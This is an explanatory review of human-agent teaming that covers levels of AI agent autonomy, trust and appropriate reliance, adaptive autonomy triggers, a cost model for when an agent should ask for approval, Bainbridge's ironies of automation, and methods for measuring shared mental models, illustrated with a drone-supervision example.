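# Adjusting an AI agent's autonomy in high-stakes work: trust, shared mental models and explanations

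## Human-agent teams: levels of autonomy, trust and mental models

A human-agent team consists of at least one person and at least one AI agent that must coordinate to finish a task. An agent here means a software or robotic system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal a person has given it, such as an autopilot that picks its own route or a coding assistant that edits files and runs them. Engineers have studied such arrangements since at least the 1970s, when the machines were remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Much of this research is about how much the agent may do without being asked, and how the person can tell when to allow this.

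In an imagined mission, one operator at a ground station supervises four drones searching a valley for military vehicles. The software plans each drone's route and flags possible targets in the camera images. Its *level of autonomy* is how much it may decide and do without the operator. For example, it might steer a drone around a storm without asking, but send an *approval prompt*, a request to allow or refuse a single action, before taking a drone down for a closer look. A *handover* is a transfer of control, as when the operator takes over one drone or later gives it back to the software. The screen shows the planned routes and a confidence figure beside every flag. Such displays of an agent's state, intentions, reasons or uncertainty are usually called *transparency*.

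After two hours, the operator feels that the flags will serve the mission. This attitude is *trust*. The operator has also begun to confirm some flags without opening the image, which is *reliance*. The software's *trustworthiness* is how good its flags actually are over this terrain and in this light. The operator expects a drone that loses its satellite signal to climb and circle. If the software sends the drone home instead, the operator and agent lack a *shared mental model* on that point, and the operator will look for the drone in the wrong place.

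Some researchers object to calling people and AI agents a team. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers words like "supertools" and "tele-bots" because he thinks "teammate" overstates what designers can deliver and blurs who is in control. The National Academies report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) considers this objection but keeps the word because people and capable agents are interdependent. A soldier relies on a map but doesn't have to coordinate roles with it, as he would with a capable agent. The report adds that team members need not be equals, and that soldiers have long worked with animals. Both sides want the human in charge, so they disagree mostly about how the word affects what designers build and what users expect.

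### Scales of autonomy

The oldest scale still in common use comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a technical report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It has ten levels. In the form that later writers usually give it, the computer does the following:

1. It offers no help, and the person decides and acts.
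2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it judges that it should.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

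The step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters most for a busy operator, because the software stops waiting for approval and acts unless the operator objects. For example, if the software proposes sending drone 2 lower while the operator spends thirty seconds on drone 1, the drone descends at level 6 but not at level 5.

A single number describes the drone mission poorly, though, because the software does several jobs. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. The drones might rate high on gathering (the cameras sweep the valley unaided), high on analysis (the software flags vehicles), low on deciding (only the operator chooses which vehicle to follow) and high on action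 (the software then flies the pursuit). They wanted designers to choose these levels carefully because automation changes a person's work as well as replacing parts of it, as it does here when the pilot goes from flying the drones to checking the vehicles the software flags.

The split also shows why a low level of automation at the decision stage does not by itself give the operator full control of the decision. If the software filters the images first, the operator chooses only among those that remain. The National Academies committee raised a similar concern about weapons. US defence policy of 2012 required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the committee observed that many kinds of AI action and recommendation may lead to the use of force, including some that occur long before a weapon is fired.

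Both of these schemes describe what the machine does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) deals with language-model agents that browse the web, run code and write documents. It defines five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user.

| Role of the user | Who plans and acts | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans; the agent helps on request | Everything: the agent carries out no suggestion of its own without approval |
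| Collaborator | Both plan and work, often in parallel | The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| Consultant | The agent leads, and asks for expertise and preferences | The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no means of taking over |
| Approver | The agent works alone until it meets a blocker or a consequential action | The user supplies what is missing, and allows or refuses |
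| Observer | The agent does everything | The user can read the logs and switch the agent off |

("Operator" is an unlucky choice of word. In the rest of the literature, and in what follows, it means whoever works with the agent, at any level.)

The consultant and approver roles are the easiest pair to confuse. In Feng and colleagues' example, an agent writing a report asks a consultant what the report needs to do, but asks an approver to accept a format it has already picked. In the drone case, the agent would ask a consultant "which matters more now, the truck or the bridge?" and an approver "follow the truck?" The second question is quicker to answer, and easier to answer without thinking. Feng and colleagues list "rubber stamping" as an open problem of the approver role, along with the difficulty of getting an agent to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need a prompt.

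Organisations have begun to use the roles to sort risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) maps the operator and collaborator roles to low risk, consultant and approver to medium, and observer to high, then combines the result with scores for factors such as data sensitivity and reversibility. Autonomy alone seems a weak basis for separating medium from high risk because, as Feng and colleagues had pointed out, an agent that needs one simple approval to do harm is about as risky as an agent that needs none.

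### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from capability, so an agent does not automatically move up these scales as it improves. They define capability as how well an agent performs on evaluations, and autonomy as the extent to which its developers have set it up to run without the user. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only do arithmetic has high autonomy if it runs unattended all day.

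*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) applied the five roles to 30 agents on the market at the end of 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity's Comet could both operate websites on a user's behalf, but ChatGPT Agent stopped for approval at sensitive steps such as a checkout, while Comet, once started, continued without asking. Many products covered several levels of autonomy. HubSpot's agent builder, for example, kept the user closely involved while setting an agent up, but could then run the finished agent with no one involved. The ratings are based on public documentation and correspondence with developers, not on tests, so they reflect how the companies described their designs.

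The level of autonomy can also vary within one workplace. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a prototype for mine dispatching that has three settings for each agent and class of situation: the agent suggests an action, acts once the dispatcher approves, or acts by itself. The last setting covers only reversible actions that someone has authorised in advance. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) ties the maximum level of autonomy to how much accountability an organisation will accept, and contrasts a coding agent, whose changes a programmer can roll back, with an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that designers can choose whether a person must approve an action, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself. For example, requiring approval before a drone releases its payload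 does not make the release reversible.

Some of the schemes collected in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) separate autonomy from capability less sharply and measure autonomy by task performance. Even Feng and colleagues partly blur the two in the test they propose. An evaluator first runs the agent with no help. If it falls short of a success threshold, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, and so on down the levels of autonomy until the agent passes. The agent is assigned the level with the least human involvement it needs to pass. This procedure finds the highest autonomy at which the agent performs well enough, so it measures capability. The result is an upper limit on sensible autonomy, and people can choose to run the agent at a lower level, as they often should in high-stakes work.

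### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, provides the field's standard definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions matter because an operator who could check every flag without any time or effort, or who would lose nothing if a flag were wrong, would not need trust.

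Lee and See described trust as an attitude shaped by beliefs about the agent. This attitude shapes an intention, which may or may not become behaviour. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting the agent's output or leaving its action alone, and it can easily differ from trust. An operator may trust the route planner but fly by hand because there is no time to set it up, or may doubt the flags but confirm them because three other drones need attention.

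An agent's trustworthiness is how well it performs the task at hand, and *trust calibration* means matching trust to that trustworthiness. Lee and See added that good calibration has to be specific. For example, an operator might rely on the route planner but doubt the target flags, and doubt them more at dusk, when the cameras pick up less detail. People can trust automation too much or too little, and Lee and See's review describes both failures. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course and run aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned, while paper-mill workers rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

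Questionnaire measures of trust in automation can be a poor guide to how much people rely on it. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a simulator experiment with 17 US Army aviators. Each aviator handled four tasks at once, in four trials of about five minutes, and could hand any task to automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. Questionnaires measured general readiness to trust automation beforehand and trust in this automation after each trial. Neither trust score predicted how much the aviators used the automation, and neither did its reliability. The kind of task and the workload did matter, and aviators under heavier load were more likely to switch the automation on when a prompt suggested it. With so few people and such short trials, the study could easily have missed a modest effect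 of trust.

Counting how often people follow an agent does not show whether they are right to follow it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers commonly use such counts to measure both trust calibration and appropriate reliance, though the two are different ideas. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting the agent when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. There are four possible outcomes, since the agent can be right or wrong and the person can accept or overrule it.

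| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Agent is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Suppose the drone software raises 100 flags, of which 90 are correct. One operator confirms them all. Another rejects eight of the ten wrong flags, but also eight of the good ones. Both make 90 correct decisions, but the first overrelies on the software in all ten of its errors, while the second does so in only two and misses eight real targets. Which record is better depends on how harmful a false target is compared with a missed one, and neither accuracy nor the rate of agreement measures that. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same criticism of research practice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, noting that people who go along with a highly accurate system score well without having judged anything.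 They found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Twenty of these used novices, so the behaviour of trained pilots or physicians has largely not been measured this way.

In a stricter version of the measure, people answer before seeing the AI's advice, and researchers count only the cases where the person and the AI differ and one of them is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two scores based on these cases. The first is the share of cases in which a person who was initially wrong switched to the AI's correct answer, and the second is the share in which a person who was initially right kept their answer despite the AI's wrong advice. Keeping the scores separate prevents a gain on one from hiding a loss on the other.

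*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering quiz questions together with AI systems, counted errors in a similar way. Teams failed to take up correct help in 3.9% of the cases where it could have saved them from a wrong answer, and AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right one. When two AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer, however, teams gave up a correct one more than 10% of the time. The method has a limit for agents that act, because the person may have no first answer to compare. The drone operator often has none, since the software found the vehicle before the operator had looked.

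### Mental models, situation awareness and workload

A *mental model* is a person's organised understanding of how something works and what it will do next. The operator's model of the drone software includes what it does when it loses its signal and which objects it tends to mistake for vehicles. Team members have a shared mental model when they understand the task and each other's roles, abilities and likely actions in compatible ways. Their understanding need not be identical. The operator does not need to know the details of the image classifier, but does need to know that it performs badly at dusk. Researchers distinguish several kinds of shared model and measure them in different ways.

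*Situation awareness* means perceiving what is happening now, understanding it and projecting what comes next. For example, an operator sees that drone 3 has slowed, understands that it is icing up and predicts that it will not reach the ridge. An operator with an excellent mental model of the software can still have poor situation awareness, for instance after spending ten minutes on another screen.

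*Workload* is the demand that work places on a person's limited attention and effort. The Army aviators who used more automation scored better on their tasks but reported no less workload. Ranes and colleagues suspect that the aviators kept monitoring the automation even when it worked. If so, their effort shifted from doing the tasks to watching the automation. An operator who stopped watching would feel less workload but would also lose situation awareness.

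### Three questions

One of three open questions in the drone mission is when the agent's autonomy should change. A level that suits a quiet search may be wrong once a flag could lead to a strike, or once four drones need the operator's attention at the same time. Either the system (*adaptive autonomy*) or the operator (*adaptable autonomy*) can change the level, and someone has to decide what should trigger the change.

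Another question is what the operator and agent must understand about each other to coordinate. The operator needs to predict the agent well enough to know when to step in. It is less obvious what the agent needs to represent about the operator, such as current workload or intentions.

An explanation, such as a line of text beside a flag giving the software's reasons for it, might help the operator confirm correct flags and reject incorrect ones. It might also make all flags more persuasive, which would reduce underreliance but increase overreliance.

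## Theories of when an agent's autonomy should change

*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a literature review for the US Army, describes three ways to divide work between an operator and a system. In a *static* arrangement, designers fix the division in advance. In an *adaptable* one, the operator changes it during the work, and in an *adaptive* one, the system changes it. An ordinary autopilot is static. The pilot can switch it on or off, but while it is on, it does the same job however busy the pilot becomes.

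Suppose a storm reaches the valley just as two flags come up. With adaptable autonomy, the drone operator opens a menu and lets the software fly drones 3 and 4 without asking. With adaptive autonomy, the software takes over those drones itself once the operator's workload passes some limit. Adaptable autonomy leaves the operator in charge but adds the task of choosing a level when the operator has least time for it. Adaptive autonomy removes that task, but the operator may not notice that two drones have started changing course on their own.

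*Adaptive Automation* (Bernabei and Costantino, 2024), a review of 181 documents, adds a hybrid arrangement in which the authority to reassign a task can itself pass between person and machine. Most of these ideas have not been put into practice. Of the 133 aviation articles that Vogl and colleagues shortlisted from the previous decade, only 13 applied adaptive automation. Most of the others were reviews or design proposals.

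### The adaptive loop

An adaptive system repeats a cycle of monitoring, estimation and adaptation. The drone software might record how quickly the operator answers flags, estimate that the operator is overloaded because the answers are slowing, and take over two of the routes. It then continues to monitor the operator, who now has less to do. Software engineers use a similar cycle of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing for programs that reconfigure themselves. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) applies this cycle to AI agents to adjust their own authority.

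The loop can easily become unstable. If the software takes over drones at a workload score of 70 out of 100, the operator's score drops to 65, the software returns the drones, and the score climbs past 70 again. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes the same fault in a light that shows green above 50% and red otherwise, so that tiny fluctuations around 50% flip it. The usual fix is *hysteresis*, which means using different thresholds for the two directions. The software might take over at 70 but return the drones only below 50. With this gap, though, the operator may spend several minutes with too little to do. Bernabei and Costantino found no settled way to decide how often a system should reallocate work: switching too fast can harm performance, and a slow switch can come too late to help.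 Each switch is also a handover, which has drawbacks of its own that experimenters have measured.

### What could trigger a change

Workload is the classic trigger for changing an agent's autonomy. The system raises autonomy when the operator has too much to do and, in many designs, lowers it when the operator has so little to do that attention may drift. Measuring workload directly means recording brain activity, heart rhythm or eye movements. Bernabei and Costantino list the drawbacks: the equipment is expensive and can be intrusive, the data are private, and the threshold for "too much" differs so widely between people that nobody can set it beforehand. The signals can also change for reasons other than workload. For example, pupils widen in dim light as well as under mental effort.

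Performance is closer to what matters, and the drone software could measure it by missed flags or slow replies. However, a missed flag can be detected only after the fact, and in the field there may be nobody who knows the right answer. Scores for the whole team also fall when the software's flags get worse, and a system that attributes the drop to a struggling operator will give more of the work to the faulty software.

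A critical event, such as a lost signal or an engine alarm, is simpler to detect and doesn't need a personal threshold. For this reason, Bernabei and Costantino consider external events the most practical trigger for factories. The system may respond alone, or it may generate options and let the person choose one and carry it out. But designers have to anticipate the events, and an event is a poor guide to whether a particular operator needs help. For example, an experienced pilot may be handling the engine alarm well when the software takes the controls.

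Task risk changes with each action, so it can trigger an approval prompt for one step and not the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes considering whether the action is reversible, whether it affects other people or outside systems, what it costs, and whether the agent has done it before in the same setting. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system for supervising agents that browse the web and write code, in which a language model judges the risk. The model's instructions require approval for anything irreversible or potentially harmful, such as sending an email or making a purchase, and whenever the model is unsure. The model can misjudge risk because it depends on context. Opening a search page is harmless in most tasks, but searching for a patient's name may irreversibly disclose private information.

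The agent's uncertainty is easy to use if the agent already produces a confidence score. An agent following the protocol in *A2H* (2026) calls a person when its confidence in its next action falls below a threshold, when the action is irreversible, or when the agent is stuck in a loop. The confidence threshold doesn't trigger a call when the agent is confident but wrong. Zabolotnii therefore proposes that low confidence may reduce an agent's autonomy, but high confidence never exempts it from an independent check. This seems right for high-stakes work, because nobody is looking for the errors an agent makes confidently.

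### Whether autonomy should follow trust

The remaining theory is that an agent's autonomy should change with the operator's trust in it. This is intuitively appealing because people resent an agent that does more than they are comfortable with, and they waste effort on one that keeps asking about things they would gladly leave to it. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) describes a model that continuously adjusts the agent's autonomy to the mission's requirements and the person's preferences, which presumably reflect trust among other things.

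Suppose drone software flags vehicles for an operator to confirm, and its flags are 95% correct at noon but 70% correct at dusk. After a good afternoon, the operator trusts the flags. A system that raised autonomy with trust would then let the software start pursuing vehicles without confirmation just as its flags got worse. The operator would open fewer images and see fewer of the errors, and so have less reason to lose trust. When an operator trusts software more than its accuracy warrants, raising autonomy with trust adds danger and may also prolong the excess trust.

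Trust in an agent also changes for reasons unrelated to that agent. In *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, de Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023) cite their earlier study, in which trust in a robot grew with experience even though the robot made many mistakes. They also describe an experiment in which people supervised four drones with automatic target recognition, and some were told how accurate each drone was. Among those who were told, participants with one drone that was only 70% accurate checked their three perfect drones more often than participants with four perfect drones checked theirs. An adaptive system that adjusted autonomy to match their trust would have reduced the autonomy of three perfect drones because of the fourth drone's errors.

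de Visser and colleagues reply to this problem with *mutual adaptation*, in which person and agent each keep adjusting to the other. The agent measures the operator's state, assesses it and adapts its behaviour, while the operator learns about the agent through training and what it communicates. What matters in this scheme is the gap between trust and trustworthiness. If trust is too high, the agent dampens expectations, for example by pointing out that its flags are poor at dusk. If trust is too low, the agent tries to repair it. In the four-drone experiment, participants checked most efficiently when they had both accuracy feedback and training with scenarios.

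So the system should correct the operator's trust, and only sometimes follow it. This approach is weak because the agent must know its own trustworthiness to tell whether the operator trusts it too much or too little. If it does know, it could set its autonomy on that basis and use its estimate of the operator's trust only to decide what to tell them. If it doesn't, it may talk the operator out of justified doubts. De Visser and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate attempts to influence trust can hamper calibration as well as aid it.

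There is still a case for taking trust into account when it is low, because an operator who distrusts the route planner will watch every turn and gain little from its autonomy until they trust it more. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) sets the modest goal of keeping trust sufficient for the task. It proposes measuring trust indirectly during the work, since trust cannot be observed directly, and varying autonomy so that people stay responsible for value judgements. Some mathematical models treat trust as a hidden variable for the agent to infer.

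### When asking is worth it

Whatever the trigger, the agent often has to choose between acting now and asking first. Let *p* be the probability that the proposed action is wrong, *H* the harm if a wrong action goes ahead, *d* the probability that the person catches the error when asked, and *c* the loss from asking, including the delay and the person's time.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *p* × *H*. If it asks, the team pays *c* for certain and still suffers the errors that the person misses, so the expected loss is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *H*. Asking is better when the second figure is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

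*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

If an agent's action has a 1% chance of error and an error causes a harm of 10,000, acting unchecked has an expected loss of 100. Asking a person to check the action adds a loss of 5 per question, and the value of the check depends entirely on that person.

| Chance that the person catches an error | Expected harm avoided per check | Gain after the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
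| 80% | 80 | 75 |
| 20% | 20 | 15 |
| 5% | 5 | 0 |
| 1% | 1 | −4 |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula that compares the cost of reviewing an action with the expected harm of leaving it unreviewed. In its simplest form, the best policy is to review every action if the expected harm is larger. This leaves out the share of errors the reviewer catches. If a review costs 5 and the expected harm is 100, a designer using the formula would send every action to a reviewer who might catch nothing. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors prevents 80 in expected harm per review, but one who catches 5% prevents only enough to cover the cost. In a fuller version of the formula, errors can spread through later unreviewed actions, and the best policy can then be to review only some actions.

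The idea of comparing expected values predates today's agents. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied it to LookOut, a Microsoft prototype that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Opening the calendar without asking is the best option if the user wants it and the worst if they don't. Asking first is slower if the user wants the calendar, but less annoying if they don't. The expected values of waiting, asking and acting change linearly with the probability, and their lines cross at two thresholds. LookOut waits below the lower threshold, asks between the two and acts above the upper one. An interruption is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on other work, so the threshold for acting rises.

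Horvitz did not need a catch rate because LookOut asked people about their own wishes, which they usually know. An operator asked to approve a drone's flag must judge whether a grey shape is a military truck, and may not know. The same person can therefore have a high *d* for questions about their own intentions and a low one for questions of fact.

Reviewers also refuse some correct actions. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a test for choosing between a person and a machine, and the test requires the rates of both misses and false alarms. Suppose the reviewer wrongly refuses 2% of correct actions, with a loss of 100 each time. Each check then adds about 2 to the expected loss, and the reviewer who catches 5% is no longer worth asking.

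The value of *d* can also vary for the same person. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that frequent or hurried approval requests can degrade the quality of review. For example, if an agent takes 500 equally risky actions a day, an operator might catch 80% of the errors in the actions they review when asked about 50, but only 5% when asked about all 500. The 50 checks would then gain 3,750 a day, and the 500 checks would gain nothing. Each prompt uses up some of the attention available for the rest, and the loss is greater if other agents are waiting for the same person, a problem that *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses.

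The inequality compares only asking with acting. If nobody is available to answer, *d* is zero and asking is pointless, but that doesn't mean the agent should act. For actions that require review, Zabolotnii counts the review as available only if a qualified person can finish it before the deadline. Otherwise the agent must wait in a safe state or stop, and may never treat silence as approval. This rule excludes level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts unless someone vetoes in time.

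### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known argument in this field also applies to the catch rate. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about chemical plants and flight decks, where designers automated what they could and left operators to monitor the machine and take over when it failed. She argued that operators therefore have to handle the hardest situations with the least practice.

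Manual skills fade without use, so even an experienced operator may lose them after months of watching a screen. Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than average. They also lack an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, whereas someone who takes over in an emergency must act on very little information. The automation may also have hidden a developing fault by compensating for it until that was no longer possible.

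Having the operator monitor the computer doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happened. And if a company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no good way to check its decisions. She found it ironic that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

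Over a year, a scheme that raises autonomy while things go well and returns control when the agent becomes uncertain leaves the operator with less practice and only the difficult cases. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible, and automatic shutdown for failures too fast for a person to handle. Vogl and colleagues likewise recommend returning control to pilots periodically. On that view, an adaptive system should sometimes lower the agent's autonomy when nothing is wrong, even if this makes the flying slightly worse that day. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) are less hopeful about such remedies. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, they extend the idea of irony, a solution that makes its problem worse, to human factors' own reliance on training, procedures and design.

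### Interdependence and the defence of levels

The roboticists Jeffrey Bradshaw and Matthew Johnson reject the assumption, shared by all these theories, that a designer can turn autonomy up or down. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, which they wrote with colleagues, discusses adaptive automation and adjustable autonomy among many attempts to make machines work more like teammates. The paper centers design on *interdependence*, meaning what each party needs from the other to do its part.

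In the drone mission, a designer who started from interdependence would go through the work step by step to identify what the operator and the software need from each other. The software depends on the operator to judge whether a truck is military. The operator needs to know where drone 2 will be in thirty seconds and needs a way to redirect it. A numbered level of autonomy doesn't specify any of these needs. Higher autonomy can even increase the need for coordination, because a drone that picks its own route has to display it to the operator, who would already know where the drone was going if steering it by hand.

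A single scale of autonomy also combines things that vary separately. Autonomy is distinct from capability, and *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* also separates it from *agency*, which is roughly the range of things an agent has the tools to do. The history of the scales supports the objectors too. Bernabei and Costantino tabulate 25 schemes from 1958 to 2007, with between three and 17 levels. The schemes would probably agree more closely if the levels were there to be discovered.

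Levels are easier to defend as a planning tool. Bernabei and Costantino note that operators and managers often picture automation as all or nothing, and that a scale shows them the options in between. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a programming team that sets autonomy separately for each class of task. The agent installs routine updates to outside code libraries on its own, consults the programmers about ambiguities in ordinary features, and needs an approved plan and step-by-step review to change the login system. The team records these decisions and revises them. After a quarter without incident, the agent keeps or gains autonomy over routine updates, while its work on the login system stays under close review.

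That scheme does not require autonomy to be a single quantity. Each level is a name for a set of arrangements, and the arrangements are the useful part. Some researchers have moved towards *working agreements*, which Bernabei and Costantino describe as setting out how and when a team divides its tasks and when responsibility for them can change. Such an agreement can keep the levels as headings and list under each one what the agent must report and how the operator can interrupt it.

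## Shared mental model theory and its measures

Even a detailed working agreement leaves gaps, and people on a fast-moving mission often have no time to discuss them. The psychologists Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas worked with military teams and had noticed that experts often coordinate without speaking, as DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) recount in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*. In the early 1990s, they and fellow psychologist Sharolyn Converse proposed that members of good teams understand the job and each other in similar ways, so each can predict what the others are about to need.

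Suppose an image analyst joins the drone operator. When a truck drives under some trees, the operator brings drone 2 down and round to the side because the analyst will want to see beneath the branches. The analyst expects this and has already stopped zooming in, though neither of them has spoken. If the operator had expected the analyst to give up on the truck, drone 2 would have flown on, and they would have had to resolve the misunderstanding by radio. On this theory, shared models should help most when talking is slow or impossible.

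### What team members can share

*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews et al., 2022) describes the original proposal, in which each person has up to four mental models. The operator and the analyst would each have a model of the task (how to search a valley), the equipment (how the cameras and flight software work), their teammates (the analyst is slow but rarely wrong) and the team's interaction (who tells whom about a flag). Later researchers often reduce these to a task model and a team model. People can agree on one but not the other. For example, the operator and the analyst may both know that somebody must log every flag, while each believes the other is doing it.

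Agreement is also different from accuracy. If the operator and the analyst both believe that a drone circles when it loses its signal, but it actually flies home, their models are similar but wrong. They will coordinate smoothly but look for the drone in the wrong place. Sometimes only agreement matters, as when two people choose which side to pass on in a corridor, an example from Andrews and colleagues. Accuracy matters too when agreement can't change the facts, such as how a plane flies. Researchers therefore often measure accuracy as well, usually by comparing each person's answers with an expert's, though some exclude accuracy from the definition of a shared model.

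Both measures are harder to apply to teams of specialists, because an analyst, for example, isn't expected to know how to land a drone. Researchers can instead test each person only on their own role, or only on their teammates' roles. Andrews and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Nancy Cooke in which teams often got better over time at the test on teammates' roles, and this improvement was associated with better performance. A related idea, *transactive memory*, applies to teams whose members know different things but know whom to ask.

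### From ratings to a number

Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they ask people questions and build a model of the model. One common method has four steps:

1. The researchers analyse the task and choose its main concepts, such as "lost signal", "climb", "circle" and "battery".
2. Each team member, working alone, rates how closely related every pair of concepts is. Eight concepts make 28 pairs, and 20 concepts make 190.
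3. Software turns each person's ratings into a network, with links between closely related concepts.
4. The researchers compare the networks.

Pathfinder, a program often used for the third step, removes links that an indirect route makes unnecessary. For example, someone's ratings might put "lost signal" at a distance of 2 from "climb", "climb" at 2 from "circle", and "lost signal" at 5 from "circle". In its usual setting, Pathfinder drops the last link because each step on the route through "climb" is shorter than 5. The remaining links show how the person organises the concepts.

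The simplest way to compare two networks is to divide the number of links they share by the number of different links in the two combined. If two people's networks have 10 links each and share 6, there are 14 different links (10 + 10 − 6), and the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. The overlap is hard to interpret without knowing the number of concepts. With eight concepts, two random networks of 10 links would share between three and four links on average, for an overlap of about 0.2. With 20 concepts, they would usually share one link or none.

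Pathfinder's similarity index, *C*, compares the networks one concept at a time. For each concept, the index divides the number of neighbours the concept has in both networks by the number it has in at least one. *C* is the average of these ratios. Suppose the operator links "lost signal" to "climb", "circle" and "battery", while the analyst links "lost signal" only to "climb" and "circle", and links "battery" to "circle" because circling drains the battery.

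| Concept | Operator's neighbours | Analyst's neighbours | Shared ÷ total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost signal | climb, circle, battery | climb, circle | 2/3 |
| Climb | lost signal | lost signal | 1/1 |
| Circle | lost signal | lost signal, battery | 1/2 |
| Battery | lost signal | circle | 0/2 |

The average is 0.54, and the simple ratio is 2/4, or 0.50. They differ because the ratio weights every link equally, while *C* weights every concept equally. "Climb" has only one link but counts as much towards *C* as "lost signal", which has three.

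Other researchers use questionnaires, or ask people to sort cards or arrange concepts on a map. The choice of method seems to affect how strongly the similarity of team members' mental models correlates with *team process*, meaning behaviour such as planning, coordinating and backing each other up. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) pooled 23 studies of this relationship. The correlation was 0.31 in studies that used Pathfinder, 0.17 in those that used card sorting or concept maps, and 0.05 in those whose methods did not represent how people organise their knowledge. The Pathfinder figure comes from only three samples, with 116 teams in total, so its exact size is uncertain. Similarity was positively related to team performance whichever method researchers used.

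All these methods capture only what the researcher thinks to ask, and the questions can change how people think about the task. Andrews and colleagues also found that many experiments on shared models never measure them. One treated a shared display as a shared task model. The National Academies committee considered shared mental models hard to measure objectively and pointed to better-developed measures of situation awareness. To measure situation awareness, for instance, an experimenter can pause a simulation and ask both people where drone 3 is. But a correct answer may come from a clear screen rather than a good mental model, and it doesn't show what either person expects if the screen fails.

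### Evidence from human teams

In the best-known early experiment, *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues, 2000), 56 pairs of undergraduates flew missions in a flight-combat simulation on a personal computer. Each student separately rated pairs of concepts, and a network algorithm scored how well the two students' models matched. Student pairs with more similar task and team models went on to work together better and perform better. Teamwork quality statistically accounted for the whole link between similarity and effectiveness, as the theory predicts if similar models help by making coordination easier.

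Students who have just met do not represent working crews well. Lim and Klein (2006) studied 71 military combat teams in the field to test whether the accuracy of mental models matters as well as their similarity. Andrews and colleagues report that the similarity of both task and team models predicted these teams' performance, and that the accuracy of task models was also associated with better performance.

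The larger of DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus's two meta-analyses pooled 65 studies with 3,738 teams. The correlations below are corrected for measurement error.

| What researchers measured | Correlation with team performance |
|---|---|
| All forms of team knowledge | 0.38 |
| Similarity of mental models | 0.30 |
| Accuracy of mental models | 0.34 |
| Transactive memory | 0.44 |

At a correlation of 0.30, similarity accounts for about 9% of the variance in team performance. The correlation was lower for objective scores (0.25) than for ratings (0.37), perhaps because raters give credit to teams that look coordinated. In this analysis, transactive memory was more strongly related to both performance and team process than similar or accurate models were. When Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues updated the analysis in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (2017), similar and accurate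 models had the stronger relationship with performance, but transactive memory still had the stronger relationship with team process.

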